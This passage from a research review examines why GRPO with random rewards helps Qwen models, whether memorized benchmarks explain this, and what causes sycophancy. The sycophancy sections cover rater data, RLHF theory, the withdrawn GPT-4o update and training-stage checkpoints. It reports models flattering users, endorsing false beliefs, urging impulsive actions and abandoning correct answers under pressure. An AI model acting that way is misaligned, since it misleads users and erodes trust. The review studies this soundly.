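When GRPO training used random or wrong rewards, Qwen models got better at reasoning, but Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve, and some got worse. Results from Qwen alone could have suggested that GRPO improves reasoning whatever it rewards. The explanation had to involve something that the Qwen models had acquired before this training and the others had not.

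Shao and colleagues proposed that training draws out a skill the model already has. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included Python code, although it had no way to run the code, and these answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. To test the idea, they made the model start each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

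In another test, the researchers gave no reward to any answer that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping, as expected if the gain came from code. Rewarding wrong answers still helped just as much on MATH-500, so the gain from that reward doesn't depend on code.

Random rewards can favour a habit even though GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which makes the random pushes on an answer cancel on average. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this effect to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can't usefully rise above 0.6 in one round. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which it never reaches because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts increases for less likely tokens but not for tokens that are already likely.

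### Skill or memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem exactly.

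Both accounts predict that Llama will gain little from random rewards, because it lacks the coding habit and the memorized problems. The failure to replicate on Llama therefore couldn't show which account was right. Wu and colleagues needed a test for which the two accounts predicted different results. They reasoned that if mathematical skill explained the gain, random rewards should still help on new problems.

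They generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen on 700 expressions of each length. Correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined the model.

This is good evidence against the idea that random rewards improve mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence for the memory explanation, because the new problems were long calculations with decimals, which may not draw on the skills that help with MATH-500. Wu and colleagues also report that the model assigned lower probabilities to its answers on the ten-step problems, typically about 0.5. If the clipping explanation is right, random rewards should do little on these problems even if MATH-500 had never leaked. New problems similar to MATH-500 in style and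 difficulty would have made a better comparison.

The starting score is also open to doubt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with its default prompt, which is close to the whole gain from random rewards. In a critique of several such results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without further training. Some of the improvement is probably the model learning to answer in the expected format.

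### Later tests of both accounts

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Shao and colleagues had seen no gain in their main runs without clipping, but with other seeds accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Clipping is therefore not necessary for the gain, though comparing a single run with clipping to a single run without it could have suggested either that it was or that it wasn't.

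The same researchers found gains in a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the gradients exploded. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have seen the test, did not gain as much. They concluded that a model's strength matters more than contamination, because a strong model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by a coin toss.

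Their formula doesn't fully support this. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, they calculate that random rewards waste $n(G-n)/G$ units of useful signal on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 3 units whether 12 or 4 are correct, so its size can't explain why the stronger model gains. They add that the stronger model's loss comes more from correct answers that go unrewarded than from wrong answers that are rewarded, but the model can't learn which answers are right from either kind of mistake.

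In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers in a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards. They tested it on 128 MATH-500 questions that it had got wrong before training and right afterwards, damping 50 neurons in one layer whenever a detector flagged a question as likely to be memorized. This made 19 of the 128 answers wrong. The detector flagged none of 100 LiveMathBench questions.

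Memory evidently contributed to some answers, but 85% of the new successes remained. Yan and colleagues also defined leaked questions as those whose answers changed from wrong to right, and a newly elicited skill would produce the same change. They limit their claim to the Qwen family.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards could improve OLMo as well. They trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average to the score of the checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining. They added an average of 26.8 points to the 13.5% starting score of a checkpoint that had a little more training on selected, higher-quality text. Four of the eight runs from that checkpoint reached between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve checkpoints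 from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above +10 at only three.

To find out whether the later checkpoint gained more because it wrote better answers, researchers trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9 with one set of answers, and 4.5 and 0.6 with the other, so something in the later checkpoint itself makes it easier to improve.

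Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned from the questions, so training may mainly have taught it to respond properly to the instruction. Mao and colleagues accept that the cause could be as superficial as the model writing out its answers more reliably.

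Leaked answers can't explain gains on newly generated problems, but they could explain part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, where the evidence of memorization is strong.

### What a failed replication can mean

A failure to replicate a result refutes a mechanism only if the mechanism should have produced that result in the new setting. The skill account and the memory account both predicted that Llama would not gain, so its failure to gain supported both. It also refuted the broader claim that GRPO improves reasoning under any reward. OLMo's failure to gain in the first study turned out to depend on the checkpoint, the task and the seed.

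Replicating a finding in a new setting shows that it holds more widely, but doesn't identify its cause if the new setting shares the same possible causes. The distilled Llama model may not be an independent test of contamination, since both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues note. Their third model, QwQ, comes from the Qwen team. By contrast, the token collapse in the ECHO study appeared in several model families, so a quirk of one family can't explain it. Comparing training recipes can also leave the cause of sycophancy uncertain, because a recipe in which sycophancy doesn't grow may lack a condition that another recipe supplies.

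### Planning a comparison that others can repeat

The number of seeds should depend on the size of the difference that matters. If runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a two-point lead 80% of the time at Li's corrected limit takes about 30 runs per loss, or 600 runs for twenty losses. Li's 100 runs used about 30 hours of GPU time at roughly $3 an hour, so training all 600 would cost around $540. Evaluation would add to this, but small models make such studies affordable. Researchers should also check that changing the seed changes the order of the data.

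For a fair comparison, researchers should tune the old method as much as the new one. They should try the same number of settings for each loss, choose among them on problems kept separate from the final test, and then run the chosen settings with new random seeds. They should take the same care with the untrained model, testing it with several prompts and scoring wrong answers separately from badly formatted ones.

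Writing predictions down before a run prevents researchers from fitting the explanation to the result. Yuan committed to the analysis before running six of the eight seeds and had to report that a prediction about which preference pairs would develop the largest gaps was wrong. Predictions are most useful when two explanations disagree about them.

Researchers could run such a test of random rewards on OLMo, because its developers publish the training data as well as the checkpoints. They could continue training one copy on a mixture that includes the MATH-500 problems and their solutions, and another on the same number of new problems of the same kind. Random rewards should then raise the first copy's MATH-500 score much more than the second's if memory explains the gain, and raise both about equally if a general skill explains it.

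## Preference data and a deployed failure: the case that human approval causes sycophancy

Researchers can rerun small training experiments with new seeds, but outsiders cannot rerun the training of a company's commercial assistant. Much of the evidence about what causes sycophancy therefore comes from records, such as choices raters made years ago and a developer's own account of a faulty update.

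The best-known explanation of sycophancy is that human approval causes it. People like answers that agree with them, so raters mark those answers as better, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy learns to agree. This explanation is right only if raters favour agreement, optimization passes their preference on to the policy, and the effect is large enough to matter in deployed assistants.

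### What raters chose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dialogues. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or a better match for the user's beliefs. A feature $\phi_i$ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. They then fitted a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature:

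$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

On unseen pairs, this regression predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. If two answers tied on every other feature, an advantage on the most influential one raised an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the most influential features, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

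A regression on existing labels can confuse a feature with others that accompany it. If agreeable answers also tend to be warmer or better written, the regression may attribute the effect of tone or quality to agreement. Sharma and colleagues included features for tone and quality, and repeated the analysis with features left out to see how much a hidden one might matter. Belief matching remained among the most predictive features. This is reassuring about hidden features that resemble the measured ones, but less so about features that GPT-4 misjudged or that none of the 23 came close to capturing.

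A bigger problem is that the feature's definition covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 labeled which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, an answer without meat matches their preferences, and raters are right to choose it. The regression also had a feature for relevance, which probably absorbed some but not all of this effect.

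Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model and crowdworkers would favor agreement over truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually gave higher scores to corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

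The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because it comes from comparing a full paragraph with one short sentence. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, but it still favours the falsehood. The researchers told a model to deceive its readers, generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The crowdworkers may not have shared the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some may have chosen the false answer because it convinced them. Researchers could separate persuasion from a preference for agreement by showing raters the same two answers after a question in which the user states no belief.

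Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, limited confounding by using a language model to rewrite answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. To test sycophancy, they took 100 questions that expressed an opinion and added praise and agreement to the answers. Human raters chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate. Commercial chat models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

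These raters showed no clear preference for flattery, but with 100 pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, which is too large to rule out a preference as small as the ones Sharma and colleagues measured. The flattery in the rewrites was also rather blatant, and people who dislike gushing praise may still like an answer that subtly agrees with them.

### When the user is right

Agreeing with a user who is right is a correct answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore classified users' claims by validity before looking at which answers raters preferred. They analysed three datasets: HH; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models; and Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

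The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

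In HH, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral one was invalid. Some of the original regression result therefore probably reflects raters preferring agreement with users who were right. But in Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreement was largest for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate, so the approval account still holds there. In all three datasets, ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome.

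Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model might learn to favour agreement in general from pairs in which agreement was correct. They did not test this, because they did not train any models on the data. A good test would be to reverse the labels wherever raters preferred agreement with a false claim, retrain the reward model and the policy, and compare the result with a run that reverses the same number of labels at random.

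### How optimization magnifies a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved how a preference in the reward changes the policy. Suppose the user states a false belief in a prompt, and we divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees.

The optimal RLHF policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. Then $Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$, and the new probability of agreement is $p\,m_1/Z$. Subtracting the old one gives

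$$\text{shift} = \frac{p\,m_1}{Z} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The numerator is the covariance, under the reference model, between agreement (1 if the answer agrees with the user, 0 if not) and $e^{r/\beta}$. Sycophancy therefore rises on this prompt exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for answers that agree than for answers that don't.

If $\beta$ is large compared with the rewards, the policy moves only a small step. In that case $e^{r/\beta} \approx 1 + r/\beta$ and $Z$ is close to 1. Writing $\Delta$ for the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones, gives

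$$\text{shift} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\; p(1-p)\; \Delta$$

With $\Delta/\beta = 0.4$, the probability of agreement rises by 0.10 if the reference model agrees half the time, but only by 0.036 if it agrees 90% of the time. These approximations are close to the exact figures of 0.099 and 0.031, which hold if all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another.

This result strengthens the approval account, because even a slight preference for agreement among raters could be enough to produce sycophancy. If agreeing answers score 0.1 points higher in reward, they win 52.5% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the optimal policy would then agree 88% of the time on a prompt where the reference model agreed 50% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the actual shift would be less than this. Still,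 the small gaps in the preference data are not strong evidence against the account.

Stronger optimization can also reverse the direction of the shift. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 10. The average reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.1 for correcting. Starting from $p = 0.5$, the optimal policy agrees 53% of the time at $\beta = 5$ but only 1% of the time at $\beta = 1$, where it almost always gives one of the rare corrections that score 10. Rare agreeing answers with very high scores would instead shift the policy towards agreement.

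Shapira and colleagues also relate the reward gap, $\Delta$, to the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices and the reward model has unlimited data, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections and the rest win 1%, agreeing answers win 54% overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09. So counting how often raters prefer agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, isn't enough to tell whether a reward model will favour it.

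Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues expect that, if shared beliefs matter, the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so a proper test would have prompt writers and strangers judge the same pairs of answers.

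### Measured reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

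The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts, and the formula predicts that a small optimization step would make the policy less sycophantic on those prompts. The overall effect depends on the size of the reward gaps and on how often the model agreed to begin with. The two instructions may also have produced differences in tone and length, which the researchers did not control.

Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-n sampling on answers from a different model. Sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement, and fell on the others. This is the expected result of choosing high-scoring answers, but it also shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point, but they didn't train this model against the rewards they had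 measured, so its sycophancy may have increased for other reasons.

Sharma and colleagues had already found mixed effects with Claude 2's reward model. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made an older Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise arguments that the user liked. Both results are consistent with the covariance formula, because the covariance depends on the prompts and on which model writes the answers.

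In another test, the researchers kept the candidate answers the same and changed only the scoring. They added a request for truthful answers to the start of each dialogue the reward model scored. The answers it selected were consistently less sycophantic than those it selected without the request. The ordinary scores therefore caused some of the sycophancy in the selected answers, even where selection reduced sycophancy overall.

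### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, because the new version was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

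*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from earlier the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later post, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' preference for agreeable answers probably made the problem worse.

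None of the checks before release stopped the update.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI weighed the experts' doubts against the user trial and released the model because users had responded well. User approval may therefore have contributed to the failure both in training, where it rewarded agreement, and in the decision to release the model.

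OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is valuable evidence because it involves a real product and amounts to an intervention. OpenAI reports that the restored version gave more balanced answers, so something in the update made the model more sycophantic. But the company withdrew all the changes at once, so the result doesn't show which of them was responsible. To separate the effects of the three changes it named, OpenAI would have to train eight models, one for each combination, and measure sycophancy in each.

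OpenAI did not publish such a comparison, the weights of the reward signals, or sycophancy scores from before and after the update. It called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it.

OpenAI's explanation also fits the approval account less well than it first appears to. One reward signal encouraged sycophancy while another restrained it, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the restraining signal also came from human preferences. If much of it did, the problem was the kind of approval and the weight it received. A click during a conversation records how the user feels at that moment, but a rater comparing two answers may notice what the more pleasant one leaves out.

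Memory could also have contributed without changing what the model had learned to prefer. OpenAI says memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, though the company has no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented user profiles. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. Real memories may be sparser or less relevant than these profiles, but the experiment shows that personal information can increase sycophancy without further training.

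### The same effect without human raters

Many developers now use models to write and judge preference data. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied such data from OLMo 3, an openly documented model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. After DPO on the full dataset, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model gave up correct answers under pressure from the user 32% of the time, up from 12%.

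A judge model rated preferred answers as agreeing with users slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Training on the Qwen pairs alone still produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the labels caused the difference, even though they did not favour visible agreement.

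Blank and colleagues think that the model picked up a difference between its two teachers, since the larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. In 15 runs with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. However, larger teachers are usually also more capable, and the trained model could be responding to that. Using one model as both teachers, with a system prompt that made it more sycophantic in one role, would keep capability roughly constant.

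In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using a judge model to score its answers. They wrote grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and a second set that rewarded the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The gap grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had selected values that were likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave results in both directions.

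Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy without human approval. These experiments don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which applies to any reward that favours agreement, whatever its source. But because of them, a rise in sycophancy after preference training is only weak evidence that human raters caused it, especially in recent models trained largely on labels from other models.

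### The starting level

The theorem also takes the initial probability of agreement, $p$, as given. If preference training raises agreement with false beliefs from 50% to 60%, raters could have caused the whole increase even though most of the finished model's sycophancy came from earlier training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. Neither source measures how much sycophancy was present before any preference training. Measuring that requires checkpoints from each stage of the same model, as in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

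## Comparing training stages to find where sycophancy begins

Early measurements of sycophancy in base models contradicted one another. Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount three in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that Google's larger PaLM base models were also sycophantic, and that instruction tuning (a form of SFT) made them more so. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

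The models came from different companies, so differences in data, size or training recipe could explain the disagreement. A few developers now publish checkpoints from every stage of one model's training, which avoids this problem. Several teams tested these checkpoints in 2026. Their results also conflict, but the reasons are easier to find because the teams often tested the same checkpoints.

### Three models followed through training

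*Don't Blame The Preferences* reports sycophancy scores at every major stage for SmolLM3 (three billion parameters), OLMo 3 (seven billion) and Tülu 3 (eight billion, built on the Llama 3.1 base model). The researchers used three tests:

- SycEval asks a maths or medical question, argues for a wrong answer, and counts how often a model that had been right becomes wrong.
- The opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, describes a user with a stated view and counts how often the model sides with it. A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%.
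- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and counts replies that validate the user's feelings, avoid clear guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
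| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers conclude that pretraining and SFT produce most of the sycophancy and that preference training contributes less.

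The strongest support comes from ELEPHANT. The OLMo 3 base model validated the user's feelings in 47% of its coherent replies to open-ended requests for advice, and the SFT model did so in 84%. Preference training then added about five percentage points.

The 92% figure is less informative because a ratio of two scores doesn't measure what a stage contributed. By the same calculation, OLMo 3's base model had 123% of the preference-trained model's SycEval score. On the opinion test, the ratio also includes the 50% that a neutral model would score. If we count only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3's SFT model had 83% of the preference-trained model's sycophancy, and OLMo 3's had 68% of the final model's.

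After preference training, OLMo 3's score rose on every test, accounting for three of the four increases, while SmolLM3's never rose. The effect of preference training evidently depends on the recipe, so an average over three recipes is a poor guide to a fourth. Each developer also trained each model only once, so the researchers' error bars cover the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs.

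OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test came after preference training, in a stage called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which normally rewards answers that a program can check. The score rose by 11.7 points, over half of the total increase since the base model. Neither side in the argument over SFT and preference data had predicted this. Tülu 3 also went through an RLVR stage, but its score rose by only 1.5 points.

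The choice of baseline can even reverse a stage's apparent effect. SmolLM3 had an extra stage of reasoning training between the base model and SFT, and its SycEval score after that stage was only 24.5%. Its score after SFT was 12.5 points lower than the base model's but 28.9 points higher than that of the checkpoint SFT started from.

### How far a claim moves a model

A model that rarely changes its answer may be hard to influence, or it may have been very sure of the answer. Yao and colleagues measured confidence and susceptibility to influence separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option letter directly from the model.

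Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the option that a suggestion $s$ names, and $p_0$ the probabilities without the suggestion. The gap is the lead of the model's answer over the named option, and the push is the part of that lead that the suggestion removes:

$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{gap}(s) = \log\frac{p(\hat a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)}, \qquad \mathrm{push} = \mathrm{gap}_0 - \mathrm{gap}(s)$$

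A flip occurs when the named option becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a wrong option, B, 10%. The gap between their log probabilities is $\log 7$, or about 1.95. If adding "I think the answer is B" to the prompt shifts the gap by 2.5 in B's favour, the model switches to B. After further training, the probabilities might be 98% and 0.5%, a gap of 5.3. The same shift would then leave the right answer about 16 times as likely as B.

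A model can even flip less often while being easier to influence. Suppose a base model's gaps on five questions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each claim pushes it by 2.5. It flips on two questions. If further training triples the gaps and doubles the push to 5, the model flips on only one.

In the real models, post-training (everything after the base model) multiplied the typical gap by between 2 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by only a few points, so the models became much surer without knowing much more. The post-trained models were no harder to push, but with a claim placed before the question, they flipped less than their base models because the larger gaps made them firmer. According to Yao and colleagues, Victor De Marez and colleagues similarly concluded in 2026 that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer.

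Yao and colleagues also varied who made the claim. Base models already ranked the sources much as the final models trained from them did, for example placing a professor above a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers compared ten such orderings between base and final models across all lineages and datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

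However, some of what looks like deference in a base model is just a greater tendency to write a letter that has recently appeared. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which answer is correct, yet it had half to all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, a statement from a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention, and one from the unreliable stranger added almost nothing.

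The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without suggesting another answer. They sorted the questions into five groups by the size of the gap and recorded how often each model abandoned its answer.

| Models | Questions with the smallest gaps | Questions with the largest gaps |
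|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1, Mistral) | At most 20% | Near zero |
| Base (Qwen2.5) | Above 20% | Near zero |
| Final, all lineages | Over 50%, and near 100% for Llama 3.1 | 6% to 52% |

At equal firmness, every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model did. This was already true after SFT, before any preference training. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave up its answer most often and preference training reduced the rate, while in OLMo-2 the rate rose at each later stage.

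When the user replied "I think the answer is B" instead, post-trained models switched answers on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For most of these models, holding an answer firmly reduced switching very little. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would change a firmly held answer less readily than a doubtful one. The exception was Qwen2.5's final model, which changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

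Base models may keep their answers after an objection simply because text predictors tend to repeat what appears earlier in the context. Researchers could check this by inserting a wrong answer as the base model's first reply. If the model keeps that answer as often as it keeps its own correct answers, it is repeating earlier text rather than relying on knowledge of the correct answer.

### Different results from the same base model

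The two studies' results for base models seem to conflict. In SycEval, all three base models abandoned correct answers more often than their SFT versions did, whereas the base models Yao and colleagues tested mostly kept their correct answers. Both teams tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so differences in method must explain the conflicting results for that model.

| | SycEval | Two-turn multiple choice |
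|---|---|---|
| Objection | Always names a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented journal article | Names no answer in one version, an option in the other |
| Timing | Half before the question, half after the first answer | After the first answer |
| Prompt for base models | A plain transcript ending in "Revised Answer:" | The chat format of the finished assistant |
| Scoring | A judge model marks the new answer right or wrong | Probabilities of the option letters |
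| Allowance for firmness | None | Compares answers with equal gaps |

Wording explains a large part of the contrast. Llama's base model abandoned 59% of its correct answers in SycEval. It abandoned at most 20% in any of Yao and colleagues' five groups when the user only objected, but switched on about half of the questions when the user named an option. The label "Revised Answer:", which post-trained models did not see, may also have encouraged base models to change their answers, because in ordinary text a revised answer usually differs from the original.

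It remains to explain why SFT appeared to reduce switching in SycEval. Splitting the scores in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by subject shows that the reduction came entirely from maths:

| Model | Maths, base | Maths, SFT | Medical, base | Medical, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6% | 37.0% | 66.1% | 86.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 76.8% | 46.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6% | 27.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% |

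On medical questions, SFT raised the rate by about 20 points in two models and made no clear difference in OLMo 3. This fits Yao and colleagues' results well.

The maths scores may reflect mistakes as much as sycophancy. SycEval counts any change from right to wrong, including an arithmetic error. When the false claim comes before the question, the model has to solve the problem again. If a base model solves a problem only 60% of the time, about 40% of its new attempts will be wrong even if it ignores the claim. SFT models are usually better at school arithmetic and would make fewer such errors. None of the eight challenges per question was a neutral request to answer again, which would have shown how often the models make errors without pressure.

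The pooled score also distorts the comparison because it covers only questions that each model first answered correctly, so the mix of subjects differs between models. The published figures imply that maths made up about a third of the tested exchanges for Tülu 3's base model and 55% for its SFT model. With the base model's mix of subjects, the SFT model's rate would have been about 62% instead of 50.9%, slightly above the base model's 59%.

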